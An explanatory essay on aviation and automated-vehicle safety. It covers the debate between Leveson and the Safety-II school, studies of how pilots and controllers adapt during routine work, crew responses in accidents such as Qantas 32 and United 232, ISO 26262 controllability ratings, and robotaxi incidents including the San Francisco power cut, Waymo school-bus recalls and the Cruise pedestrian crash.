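Leveson considers Safety-I, as Hollnagel and his followers describe it, a straw man. She has worked in safety engineering for 40 years and contributed to the reports on the Columbia, Deepwater Horizon and Texas City accidents, and she writes that she does not recognise Safety-I as a description of the work. Engineers have been analysing hazards before anything goes wrong since at least the 1950s, when the American missile programmes needed to prevent accidents that could not be allowed to happen even once. A later version of her paper, aimed mainly at health care, adds that hospitals sterilise their instruments without waiting for an outbreak.

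She thinks Hollnagel has confused two fields. Workplace safety deals with things like falls and injuries on an assembly line, and its practitioners have often concentrated on whether workers follow the rules. Product and system safety deals with the design of aircraft, reactors and weapons. She says Hollnagel's description may fit parts of workplace safety but does not fit product and system safety.

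Leveson's charge is partly fair. Darby (2014), in *Work-As-Done*, quotes Hollnagel's definition of Safety-I, which includes "eliminating the causes of malfunctions and hazards". So Hollnagel did not claim that safety engineers only clean up after accidents, although his comparison of the two approaches calls Safety-I "reactive". Leveson accepts one part of his description, that most engineers still explain accidents as a chain of failures, each causing the next. She considers that model too simple.

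Leveson's second argument is that safety engineers work on hazards, which are different from failures. She gives the example of a gun that is reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, away from the shooter, but just as reliable and very dangerous in a crowded shopping mall. If safety depends on context, a good hazard analysis must include cases in which every part works, and the dead traffic lights would be an ordinary case for it. This refutes the claim that all hazard analysis is failure-focused. It is a weaker reply where engineers still rely mainly on FMEA, a method that by her account is spreading in health care while other industries phase it out.

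Leveson also considers "things that go right" too vague to be useful to an engineer. Passengers enjoying their flight is a thing that goes right, but it has no bearing on whether the aircraft crashes. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and poison its surroundings on the same day, so an increase in what goes right need not reduce what goes wrong. Hollnagel's sum of successes and failures works only if every operation is either a success or a failure, not both. Leveson's objection is sound, but a researcher can avoid it by specifying who does what. For example, one could find out whether crews who slow down when they expect a delay ahead keep larger gaps.

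Leveson comes close to the Safety-II view she is attacking when she discusses the role of people. She writes that engineers leave people in systems because people can vary what they do and deal with the unexpected, and that designers would automate an operator's job if they could describe it completely in procedures. She says engineers have long believed this and did not need Safety-II to discover it. In the later version, she says that the pressure to remove pilots from cockpits comes from cost and a pilot shortage, and that the FAA is resisting single-pilot flights for safety reasons.

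Leveson's 2020 paper says that engineers regard people as an asset. That may be true of airliners, but Uber's plan for air taxis treated the pilot as a danger to be removed. A footnote allows for "totally automated cars" as a possible exception and says that the outcome of that effort is unclear. The exception matters for driverless vehicles because their developers are replacing the driver without a complete description of what drivers do. By Leveson's reasoning, engineers used to leave the person in place in that situation.

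### Designing for people who adapt

Leveson agrees that resilience is worth having, and in 2006 she co-edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and David Woods. But she criticizes Safety-II for relying on operators to supply resilience and neglecting the system in which they work. She argues that people can adapt only if the design lets them know that a hazardous state has arisen, gives them accurate information in time to use it, and leaves them some action that will help.

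Her examples show each condition failing. In some incidents, an autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, and the pilots learned of the problem too late to diagnose it. During a landing in Warsaw, an Airbus A320's software wrongly registered the aircraft as airborne and prevented the crew from using reverse thrust to slow down. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the tsunami flooded the basement that held the electrical equipment, leaving skilled operators without instruments or the means to act. Knowing only that operators are adaptable would not have been enough for a designer to fix any of these problems.

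In the 2020 version of the paper, the first condition was that people must be aware that a hazardous state has occurred. The later version of Leveson's text adds "or a precursor to that hazardous state". The addition brings the condition closer to the case of the captain, who acted on a storm cloud before any hazard existed, but a designer would still have to know which precursors captains look for.

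Leveson wants the design to set limits on adaptation too. People should be free to vary their work within safe boundaries, but the system should enforce those boundaries where they matter enough. Her example is the locked cockpit door, which keeps attackers out but in the Germanwings crash also kept the captain out while the co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountain. She still thinks the lock is right because attackers are the more likely danger. She also argues that long success can mislead people about where the boundary lies, which is a risk for anyone who studies only uneventful work.

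### Replies, and the disagreement that remains

Provan, Woods and colleagues wrote *Safety II professionals* (2020) before Leveson's paper appeared, so it states the opposing position but does not answer her. They replace Hollnagel's two labels with "centralized control" and "guided adaptability". Under the first, an organisation decides what is safe, writes it down and checks that people comply. This assumes, they say, that the plan for work is substantially complete. They think it never is, because goals conflict, resources run short and conditions change, and that operations succeed because responsible people fill the gaps in the plan. In their view, the safety professional's job is then to help people adapt well and to judge when they should keep to the plan.

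The evidence that Provan and colleagues cite supports both sides on whether Safety-I exists. In a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, more than 60% in every country said that their tasks included checking compliance with procedures, investigating accidents and auditing workplace behaviour. These tasks look much like Safety-I, but most of them concern workplace safety, where Leveson said Safety-I might be found. Provan and colleagues also concede that Safety-II has created practical difficulties for the people meant to apply it, and that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve outcomes under the existing approach.

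In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) finds that writers on all three approaches, including Leveson's Safety-III, have dealt with risk only to a limited degree. He thinks the concepts and methods of risk analysis would help people understand the approaches, decide where each is suitable and apply it. Leveson, by contrast, wants to rely less on probabilities, which she considers inaccurate for complex systems. The LOPA calculation for the captain's approach offers some support for both views. Its result was wrong by a factor of ten because of one starting rate that nobody had questioned, but an analyst who recorded how uncertain that rate becomes without captains would have had a reason to check it.

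The two camps have more in common than their tone suggests. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) traces resilience engineering partly to the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, and Leveson credits Rasmussen with the ideas behind her conditions for recovery. Both camps want hazard analysis to continue and people to have the means to adapt.

Leveson differs from Provan and colleagues on whether designers can control hazards well enough that safety need not depend on improvisation. She writes that engineers know the design of what they build and that "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises from how the parts interact. On this view, an accident shows that the design did not control some hazard, and the remedy is better analysis and design. But she also says that resilience "will always be limited" and that she has never met an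 engineer who believed everything can be foreseen. Provan and colleagues think any plan will always have gaps, so they would put more of the available effort into the people who fill them.

The San Francisco power cut fits either view. Someone who follows Leveson can say that a standard method could have identified "confirmation arrives too late" as a hazard, and that Waymo has since changed the design. A resilience engineer can answer that the next large disturbance will be different and will need somebody to cope with it. In a driverless car, that job falls largely to the remote staff. During the backlog, the design did not meet Leveson's condition that they have information in time to use it.

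## What do people do that keeps operations safe, and how has it been studied?

Leveson and her critics disagree about how far safety should depend on people adapting, but both accept that people do adapt. To study how this happens in ordinary work, Holbrook and colleagues asked pilots and air traffic controllers for examples, then searched flight recordings for signs of the same behaviour. Pilots described changing their pace because the aircraft ahead was slow, much like the imaginary captain who slows early.

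### Asking pilots and controllers

The team interviewed 21 airline pilots at a US airport during their breaks between flights. Each pilot described an unplanned or unexpected event from routine work, and the interviewers had prepared follow-up questions about anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. Earlier researchers had described a disturbance to a group and asked how its members would deal with it. People can answer that question from the manual, but when they recall a real event they are more likely to describe work-as-done, meaning how the work actually happens.

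The team then coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the actions into strategies. This table gives some of them, with examples from the controllers included:

| Ability | What pilots and controllers reported doing |
|---|---|
| Anticipating | Realising that a published arrival will not work today; comparing the time a task needs with the time left; deciding in advance to abandon the landing if the aircraft ahead stays on the runway |
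| Monitoring | Listening to other crews on the shared radio frequency; hearing stress or inexperience in a voice; noticing that the controls feel different; keeping track of one's own workload |
| Responding | Changing speed to help another aircraft; negotiating a new route; waiting for more information before acting; dropping or shortening tasks when time is short |
| Learning | Running through a procedure mentally before using it; applying rules of thumb; teaching a colleague; telling other aircraft what has just happened |

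Some of these actions don't help the crew's own aircraft. Pilots who had hit a bird reported it over the shared frequency, which warned the aircraft behind and let controllers alert others. Reporting also added to the pilots' workload at a bad moment. The pilots described safety as their first goal, with helping others, efficiency and comfort below it. An engineer who designed an automated aircraft only to complete its own flight safely would have no reason to make it report bird strikes.

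*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the FAA, quotes similar examples from interviews by Kiernan, Cross and Scharf. One crew heard that controllers near Washington were starting to delay traffic. The crew worked out that they could circle for 20 to 25 minutes before having to divert, so they had a plan by the time they had to circle. Another pilot listened in on the cabin crew's intercom and learned early that a passenger was unwell.

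The 12 tower controllers in the NASA study had an average of 33 years' experience. Ten estimated that they showed resilient performance at least once per session, which is one of several periods of duty in an eight-hour shift. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure spelled out, and seven of those nine said they did so daily. Eleven of the 12 said they added safety buffers and practised "defensive controlling" at least once a session. Of the behaviors they reported, this is the closest to what the captain did when she kept extra distance.

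These are the controllers' own estimates, and the team gave them a presentation on resilience engineering before asking. Hearing that resilience keeps aircraft safe would incline anyone to report being resilient. Still, the controllers didn't agree with everything. Only three said they invented workarounds at least once a session, and another three said they did so about once a month or less. The pilots heard no such presentation, but the team didn't ask them how often anything happened, so their interviews provide only a list of strategies.

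In group discussions, the controllers also explained why so little of this reaches the safety reports. All of them had filed incident reports, but none had used the narrative to describe what went well. They saw adapting to routine disturbances as "what they get paid to do". They thought colleagues might report something extraordinary, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud, but would be reluctant to report anything less. Adding "anticipated potential problem" to the form would not be enough, because a controller who anticipates problems all day may see nothing to report.

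### Traces in flight recordings

Pilots can explain why they slowed down, but they may misremember when and by how much. Flight recorders record those details accurately, but not the pilots' reasons. Airlines already search these recordings for unwanted events, such as an aircraft flying too fast at 1,000 feet on its way to land. Holbrook and colleagues looked for flights that had been on track to be too fast at that point but slowed down in time.

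The researchers took 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet and 500 that were not, and chose 60 of the 300 variables available for each flight. They trained a neural network on half of the flights and kept the rest for validation and testing. At each point in a descent, the network scores how closely the flight so far resembles one that will end too fast. The researchers then searched the flights that had ended normally for scores that rose and then fell.

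The report shows two such flights. On the first, the target speed was higher than usual for that stage of the descent. After the crew lowered it, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed and the score dropped sharply. On the second, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed until the pilot reduced the rate of descent. It was still faster than 90% of the normal flights at that stage, but its speed at 1,000 feet was acceptable.

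The two flights show that such corrections can be found in recordings, but the report does not give the number of the 500 normal flights that contained one. The network's score also probably overstates the chance that a flight in service will end too fast, because half the flights in the sample did, and the share in service is presumably much smaller. Suppose that 1 in 100 flights in service ends too fast, and that some pattern in the recordings appears on 45% of those flights and 5% of the others. In the balanced sample, 90% of the flights with this pattern would end too fast, so an accurate network would give them a score of 0.9. Among 10,000 flights in service, the pattern would appear on 45 that end too fast and 495 that do not, so the real chance would be about 8%.

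Some of those 495 crews would have corrected a developing problem. Others would have landed normally without doing anything unusual, and for them the high score was a false alarm. To separate the two groups, a researcher would need to compare flights on which the crew acted with similarly scored flights on which it did not, but the report does not make this comparison.

The team's other study of recordings concerned a check that pilots must do before take-off, moving the rudder, ailerons and elevators as far as they will go in each direction to make sure they work. The rules let pilots choose when and where to do it. On 980 departures from Barcelona, 478 crews (48.8%) did it at the same right-angle turn, where they joined the taxiway that runs alongside the runway. The five most common places, all right-angle turns, accounted for 67.7% of the checks. No crew did it before starting to taxi.

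Holbrook and colleagues suggest that crews wait for this turn because from there they can probably see the runway and the queue, and they no longer have to find their way. Crews would then have attention to spare and a good idea of how soon they will take off. This is plausible, but habit could produce the same pattern if new pilots copied the captains who trained them. The recordings also don't link where crews did the check to anything that went better or worse afterwards. The team proposes interviewing pilots who use the airport. An engineer who wants software to prompt the check would need to know the pilots' reasons, because a prompt at the wrong moment could distract a crew that is still looking for the right taxiway.

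Stewart's study of published arrivals could not explain why so few flights complied fully, but safety reports can supply some of the reasons. Sarter and colleagues cite later work by Holbrook and others on deviations from these arrivals that people had reported to NASA. More than 40% of the deviations were intentional, and the causes included traffic conflicts, runway changes and flaws in the arrival procedure itself. People choose what to report, so the figure may not hold for all 10 million flights, but the reports confirm that some deviations were deliberate adjustments.

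### Accidents that could have been worse

Sarter and colleagues also studied 14 accidents between 1988 and 2018 in which the crew helped to prevent a worse outcome. They used Jens Rasmussen's three levels of performance. Skill-based performance is practised flying that needs little conscious thought. Rule-based performance means recognising a known problem and applying its procedure, such as the checklist for a failed engine. Knowledge-based performance means working out a plan for a situation no rule covers, often by trial and error.

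Many of the useful actions did not fit neatly into these levels, because the crew changed an existing procedure. On Southwest Flight 1380 in 2018, a fan blade broke off in an engine and debris damaged a cabin window. The checklist for landing on one engine specified 15 degrees of flaps, the wing panels that let an aircraft fly more slowly. The captain chose 5 degrees because she was worried about keeping control. Her handbook gave no approach speed for that setting on one engine, so she added 20 knots to the 160-knot speed for 15 degrees. One passenger died from the damage to the cabin, and the other 148 people on board survived. Sarter and colleagues added this kind of adjustment to Rasmussen's scheme as a step between recognising which rule applies and carrying it out.

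The pilots of TACA Flight 110 had no suitable rule to adjust. In 1988, rain and hail stopped both engines of their Boeing 737 on its way into New Orleans, and no airport was close enough to reach. The captain aimed for a canal. At around 1,500 feet, the first officer noticed a strip of grass on top of a levee beside the canal. The captain flew the aircraft partly sideways to lose speed, a very unusual manoeuvre for a large airliner, then landed on the grass, and all 45 people on board survived.

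The crew of Qantas Flight 32 adjusted procedures and devised their own solutions. On 4 November 2010, their Airbus A380 was climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board when an oil fire broke an engine apart. Fragments punctured the left wing, caused fuel leaks and disabled one hydraulic system and the anti-lock brakes. The monitoring system displayed 137 alerts, and the crew had to work through procedures for more than 50 failures.

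The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew delayed landing and circled east of the airport for about 50 minutes while they worked out what was still functioning. Five pilots were on the flight deck, two of them senior captains who were there to check the others. The captain flew while his colleagues dealt with the alerts. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw fuel leaking from it. The crew then read the fuel procedures more sceptically and stopped moving fuel between the wings, because they doubted that the system was intact.

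The aircraft was 50 tons over its maximum landing weight, and the landing-distance software could not produce an answer. The crew had entered a wet runway, but they knew it was dry. When they removed that condition, the software calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. The captain set the two outer engines to equal thrust and adjusted his speed with the remaining inner engine, which pulled the aircraft to the side less than an outer engine would. The autopilot disconnected twice during the approach, the second time at about 800 feet. The captain then flew by hand, and the aircraft stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway.

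Fuel was still leaking, and the brakes were much hotter than normal. The crew asked the firefighters to put foam on them and kept the passengers on board until the risk of fire had fallen. Everyone then left by the stairs, unhurt. Seven months earlier, the captain of Cathay Pacific Flight 780 had more reason to hurry, because there was fire and smoke at the landing gear. He ordered an emergency evacuation in Hong Kong, and 57 passengers and six cabin crew were hurt during it.

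The designers of the A380 had foreseen many of the individual failures and written a procedure for each. The crew judged which procedures to trust when so many things had failed together. There were five pilots, with ample fuel and a dry runway, so nobody can tell from this one flight how two pilots with less time would have managed.

Sarter and colleagues chose the accidents because they ended better than expected, and deliberately left the crews' mistakes out of the analysis. For example, after part of the cabin roof tore off Aloha Flight 243, the crew descended at 280 to 290 knots, although their checklist said to limit speed if the structure was in doubt. The crew of Air Transat Flight 236 lost fuel by pumping it towards a leaking line. Sarter and colleagues also didn't look for crews who departed from a checklist and made things worse, so the 14 cases show that adapting a procedure can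 save lives, but not how often it does.

One of the cases has a comparison group. On United Flight 232 in 1989, an engine failure disabled all the controls that steer a DC-10, and the crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived the crash landing. Investigators later had other DC-10 pilots try to fly this way in a simulator, and none could control the aircraft with any precision. The investigators concluded that nobody could have landed it successfully on a runway. This comparison is much stronger evidence for the crew's contribution than a good outcome alone.

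### Five losses of engine power

Sarter and colleagues compared three of their cases with two deadlier accidents to see what separates good outcomes from bad ones. All five aircraft lost power in both engines.

| Flight | Height when power failed | Airport in range | Crew communication | Communication with controllers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | 16,500 ft | No | Good | Good | 1 of 45 injured |
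| Air Transat 236 | 39,000 and 33,000 ft | Yes | Good | Good | 18 of 306 injured |
| SAS 751 | About 3,000 ft | No | Good | Good | 92 of 129 injured |
| Tuninter 1153 | 23,000 and 22,000 ft | Yes | Good | Poor | 16 of 39 killed |
| TransAsia 235 | About 1,500 ft | No | Insufficient | Delayed | 43 of 58 killed |

They conclude that good communication and staying calm made much of the difference. Confusion or panic affected both crews whose flights had many deaths and none of the other three. But they rate the Tuninter crew's communication as good in their own table, which complicates the conclusion about communication. That crew had difficulty with a controller whose limited English made the pilots repeat their requests.

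The flights also differed in ways that had little to do with composure. The Tuninter aircraft had fuel gauges meant for a smaller model, which showed plenty of fuel when the tanks were empty, so its crew kept trying to restart the engines. Air Transat 236 could glide to an airport in the Azores partly because controllers had earlier moved its route about 60 miles south. On TransAsia 235, only one engine failed, and the crew shut down the other by mistake. The two deadlier accidents involved the same type of propeller aircraft, and their captains had fewer flying hours than the other three captains. With five cases and at least as many differences between them, the comparison can suggest causes but can't separate their effects.

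Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, also included bad outcomes. They studied 20 safety reports and five accidents that FAA staff had picked, among them Qantas 32 and the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302. In their view, experienced crews made well-timed and effective decisions, and time pressure before a malfunction could make the response worse. According to the safety reports, pilots also find it hard to know when to stop troubleshooting and start planning to divert. Checklists worked in several of these cases, so crews did not always need to adapt the procedure. Chandra and colleagues call their inferences from the accidents "somewhat speculative", which seems right, since it is easier to see good judgement in a crew when you know they survived.

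Simulators let researchers give different pilots the same problem. Sarter and colleagues describe an experiment by Martin and others in which pilots had to abandon an approach at a set height. Those who had been startled began about five seconds later on average. At a typical descent of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft loses nearly 60 feet in that time. Landman and others tested a memory aid for startle called COOL (calm down, observe, outline, lead). Pilots who used it made better decisions in simulated emergencies, such as cargo sliding towards the tail, although some found it too elaborate for a real emergency. Researchers can isolate the effect of startle in such experiments, which they cannot do with the five accidents, but the pilots know they are in a simulator.

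### What the second pilot adds

Airlines and manufacturers are considering flights with one pilot, or with one at the controls while the other rests. Sarter and colleagues conclude that a second pilot shares the work, watches the instruments and surroundings, and helps to handle emergencies. In half of the 14 accidents they studied, two pilots needed help from another pilot who happened to be on board. On American Airlines Flight 1400, which had an engine fire in 2007, an off-duty pilot spoke to the cabin crew and passengers and helped to investigate a nose wheel that would not come down. On United 232, the pilot who came forward to work the throttles had once practised flying with thrust alone in a simulator.

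These cases are good evidence that two pilots can be too few in a severe emergency. They are weaker evidence about how a single pilot with better automation would do, because none of the 14 flights was flown that way. Sarter and colleagues found some of the cases through the airmanship awards of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union that campaigns to keep two pilots on every flight deck, including in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024). That does not make the accounts wrong, but a crew whose second pilot made no difference is unlikely to receive an award for saving a flight.

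An experiment by Lachter and others, summarised by Sarter and colleagues, comes closer to a test. Pairs of pilots handled abnormal situations in a simulator, once side by side and once in separate rooms with only a voice link. Their performance and workload hardly differed, but when separated they were less sure who was doing what and which actions the other had completed, and they preferred to sit together. Part of a second pilot's contribution therefore seems to depend on the pilots seeing each other. For example, one can see the other's hand move towards the wrong lever without being told. The experiment did not include flights with only one pilot.

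### Learning from ordinary flights

Several organisations now collect information about flights on which nothing went wrong. Sarter and colleagues list a Learning and Improvement Team at American Airlines, an Operational Learning Review at Cathay Pacific and a programme for monitoring normal operations at ENAIRE, which runs Spain's air traffic control. The Flight Safety Foundation promotes this approach as "Learning From All Operations". The British pilots' union BALPA has joined that initiative and plans to ask its members how they dealt with technical faults, bad weather and other difficulties. Because a union has an interest in showing that pilots are indispensable, these accounts will be more useful for identifying strategies than for estimating how often pilots use them.

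American Airlines' flight safety department has produced one of the few figures on how often crews adapt. Using observations and interviews, it reported in 2021 that crews had to adapt a standard rule or procedure on 42% of flights because of something such as weather, air traffic control or a technical problem. This is about twice the 20% of flights on which LOSA observers noted a malfunction, as expected, since the definition is wider. The 42% figure depends on what an observer counts as adapting, and it does not measure how many of these flights would have been less safe if the crew had kept to the procedure.

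NASA researchers have been working on better ways to collect such evidence, and the *21st International Symposium on Aviation Psychology* (2021) included several of their papers. Feldman and colleagues studied how people who file safety reports describe actions that kept a flight safe. Mumaw and colleagues examined what observers can learn on normal flights using different frameworks, and Stephens and colleagues evaluated realistic simulators for studying how crews cope with disturbances.

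Samu and Kiernan (2025), in *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management*, proposed using lessons from routine flights in systems that run during a flight. For instance, software could alert the crew that an approach was becoming unstable in time for them to abandon it. This resembles what the NASA network did with old recordings, and it would face the same question about false alarms, which Samu and Kiernan acknowledge. They add that pilots will need assurance that airlines won't use the data to punish them. The paper is a position paper with no new measurements. It uses the LOSA figure of 20% for how often crews intervene, but that figure counts flights with a malfunction, not interventions.

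In the ALPA article, the NASA team gives a practical reason to watch how a flight goes as well as how it ends. When an airline introduces a new tool, flights may keep ending well because the tool helps or because pilots work around it. Suppose a new display sometimes recommends too steep a descent, and crews learn to ignore it. The landing records would look the same as before, and an airline with only those records might conclude that the display could safely fly the descent by itself.

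## What happens when a machine takes over work whose safety role was never recorded?

An airline that let the new display fly the descent would lose a protection it didn't know it had, because its crews had been correcting the display. A routine step in car safety analysis can cause the same loss. Engineers assessing brakes or lights may assume that a driver will cope if they fail, and so set a lower standard for these parts. That lower standard still applies when the car no longer has a driver.

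### Credit for a driver whom nobody describes

ISO 26262 is the international standard for failures in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and harm as injury to people, as summarised in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). This definition of a hazard is narrower than Thomas's, which covers any system state that can lead to a loss.

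Engineers rate each hazard, in a given driving situation, on three scales. Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for injuries likely to kill. Exposure runs from E1 for situations that hardly ever arise to E4 for common ones. Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard's lookup table gives the same result as adding the three numbers: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Lower totals need only ordinary quality control.

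Take the brake booster, which multiplies the force of the driver's foot, and suppose that it fails in city traffic. With illustrative ratings, the analysis might look like this:

| Who is driving | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, who presses much harder | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Software that cannot press harder | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

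If the booster failed 1,000 times in traffic, a C1 rating would mean that at most about ten of those failures ended in harm. Without a driver to press the brake pedal harder, the number could approach 1,000, minus the times when the road ahead happened to be clear, even though the booster would be as reliable as before.

A "C1" rating means that drivers cope, but it doesn't show how. A careful analyst writes the reason beside it, but a company that fits driving software to another firm's car may never see that analysis. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that such a company may have to guess which responses its software must supply. They list several that they have noted or experienced themselves, such as pumping the brakes when the anti-lock system times out on a slippery road, controlling the car after a tyre bursts,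 and stopping by starlight when the lights fail at speed. Some of these matter less to a machine. A car that navigates by laser scanner can manage without headlights, although other road users may not see it.

Koopman, Kane and Black want the company to obtain or reconstruct the original assumptions, then show that the software can do what the driver did. If the assumptions are unavailable, they recommend running FMEA and HAZOP on the vehicle and treating every defect reported in comparable production cars as possible. Their examples include uncommanded acceleration and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's true direction. They explain the pitfall well but describe no driverless car crash caused this way, so how much harm it has done is unknown.

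Controllability also covers only malfunctions. Koopman and Widen point out that drivers have other duties, such as dealing with situations nobody planned for, recognising when conditions are too bad to continue, fitting in with other road users and obeying the law. An analyst who works only from malfunctions has no reason to rate how well a driver performs any of these duties. Most of the trouble robotaxis have had in public involves at least one of them.

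### One queue for 829 cars

Waymo's first account of the San Francisco power cut gave no number for the cars that stopped. At a hearing in January 2026 its representative declined to provide one and cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company filed the figures with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. on 20 December, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car eventually continued by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. (Its notice also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.)

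The 1,593 stops are a poor measure of the harm because they include cars held up in ordinary jams. Many human drivers must also have sat still for two minutes that evening, but nobody counted them. The city's own records are more informative. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 concerned Waymo cars that blocked public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo car also obstructed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The agency concedes that the city did not design these records to evaluate driverless cars and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

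A human driver facing that ambulance would very probably have moved without calling anyone first, even if that meant driving through the dark traffic lights. The city's emergency dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold.

Human drivers also decide separately, so one driver's hesitation at a junction with dead traffic lights doesn't slow a driver two miles away. When Waymo's cars were unsure, they all asked the same remote staff for help. Some lights had been out since noon with no notable trouble, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them. The queue was a common cause, like the mud that covers both cameras. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, and such a jam is hard to clear for an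 operator that treats each car as independent.

Waymo had prepared for dark traffic signals. It has not published its hazard analysis, but it calls the combination of circumstances that day a "novel challenge" and later added an alert for sudden rises in requests, which suggests that nobody had planned for the surge. The surge was foreseeable. In 2024, after a concert overloaded the phone network and a line of robotaxis stopped nearby, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if an earthquake cut the power to the traffic signals.

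### Emergency scenes

Koopman and Widen note that by August 2023 the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, although nobody had definitively shown that any of them harmed a person. They also mention a car that dragged fallen power lines and yellow tape from an emergency scene down the street. They contrast this with a human driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead and takes another road to avoid the chaos. Like the captain who saw the storm cloud, she acts before she has a problem, so the fire crew never learns that she was coming.

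San Francisco tries to make up for the missing foresight by messaging operators to avoid an area. During the power cut, dispatchers sent two such messages about a fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. By 5:43 they were calling Waymo about a car that fully blocked the street, and ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold. Firefighters who meet such a car first try hand signals, as they would with a human driver. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's speaker, and as a last resort they move the car themselves.

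A failure-focused analysis would probably overlook this, because under ISO 26262 a hazard comes from a malfunction, and a car that stops because its software is unsure is doing what its designers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, does cover functions that work as specified and still aren't good enough, but Koopman and Widen find that it too assumes most losses will be crashes. They doubt that a car company has the resources to analyse every effect on the wider city. They suggest fixed constraints instead, such as requiring the car to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk the software estimates.

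It is not known whether the companies' analysts considered the risk of obstructing fire engines and rated it low, or never listed it. They could have recorded it in an STPA that included the hazard "the car blocks the junction". Human drivers also get in the way of fire engines, and without a count of those cases nobody can tell how much worse robotaxis are per mile.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped correctly but set off again while children could still have been crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, traces this to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted the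 behaviour of others, after which the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking the bus and should move.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November. A human driver would know that a bus with its stop arm out isn't about to move, so making room for it is pointless. Software that had only the rule about not impeding buses would need a second rule for when the first one doesn't apply.

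This is weak evidence for unrecorded work, though, because the duty to stop is in the traffic code. It is unclear from the recall report whether anyone had listed the conflict between the two rules. The report does show that a feature meant to help other road users can become dangerous after a change elsewhere in the software, and that the checks before release missed the danger.

A later case complicates the comparison with people. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children on 12 January 2026. The car sent its remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. They were ordinary passenger vehicles,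 presumably driven by people, so most of the human drivers in this account did worse than the car did before it sent the query.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not yet determined a cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the findings. The agent's answer was wrong, but investigators have not yet established what the agent could see or why the car needed to ask. They have since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

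### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. She was severely injured. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines their timelines, counting in seconds from the moment the car hit her:

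| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the far crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car and a Nissan beside it are already accelerating towards it. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in it. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan, with a human driver, hits her at 21.7 mph. |
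| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

Exponent accepted that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved before the impact, on seeing a person stranded in the next lane with a car heading toward her. The Cruise software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Cruise staff argued that tracking a pedestrian through such a crash was impractical, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Even without anticipating the crash, the Cruise vehicle could have avoided her completely by braking at the moment she entered its lane, according to Exponent's analysis.

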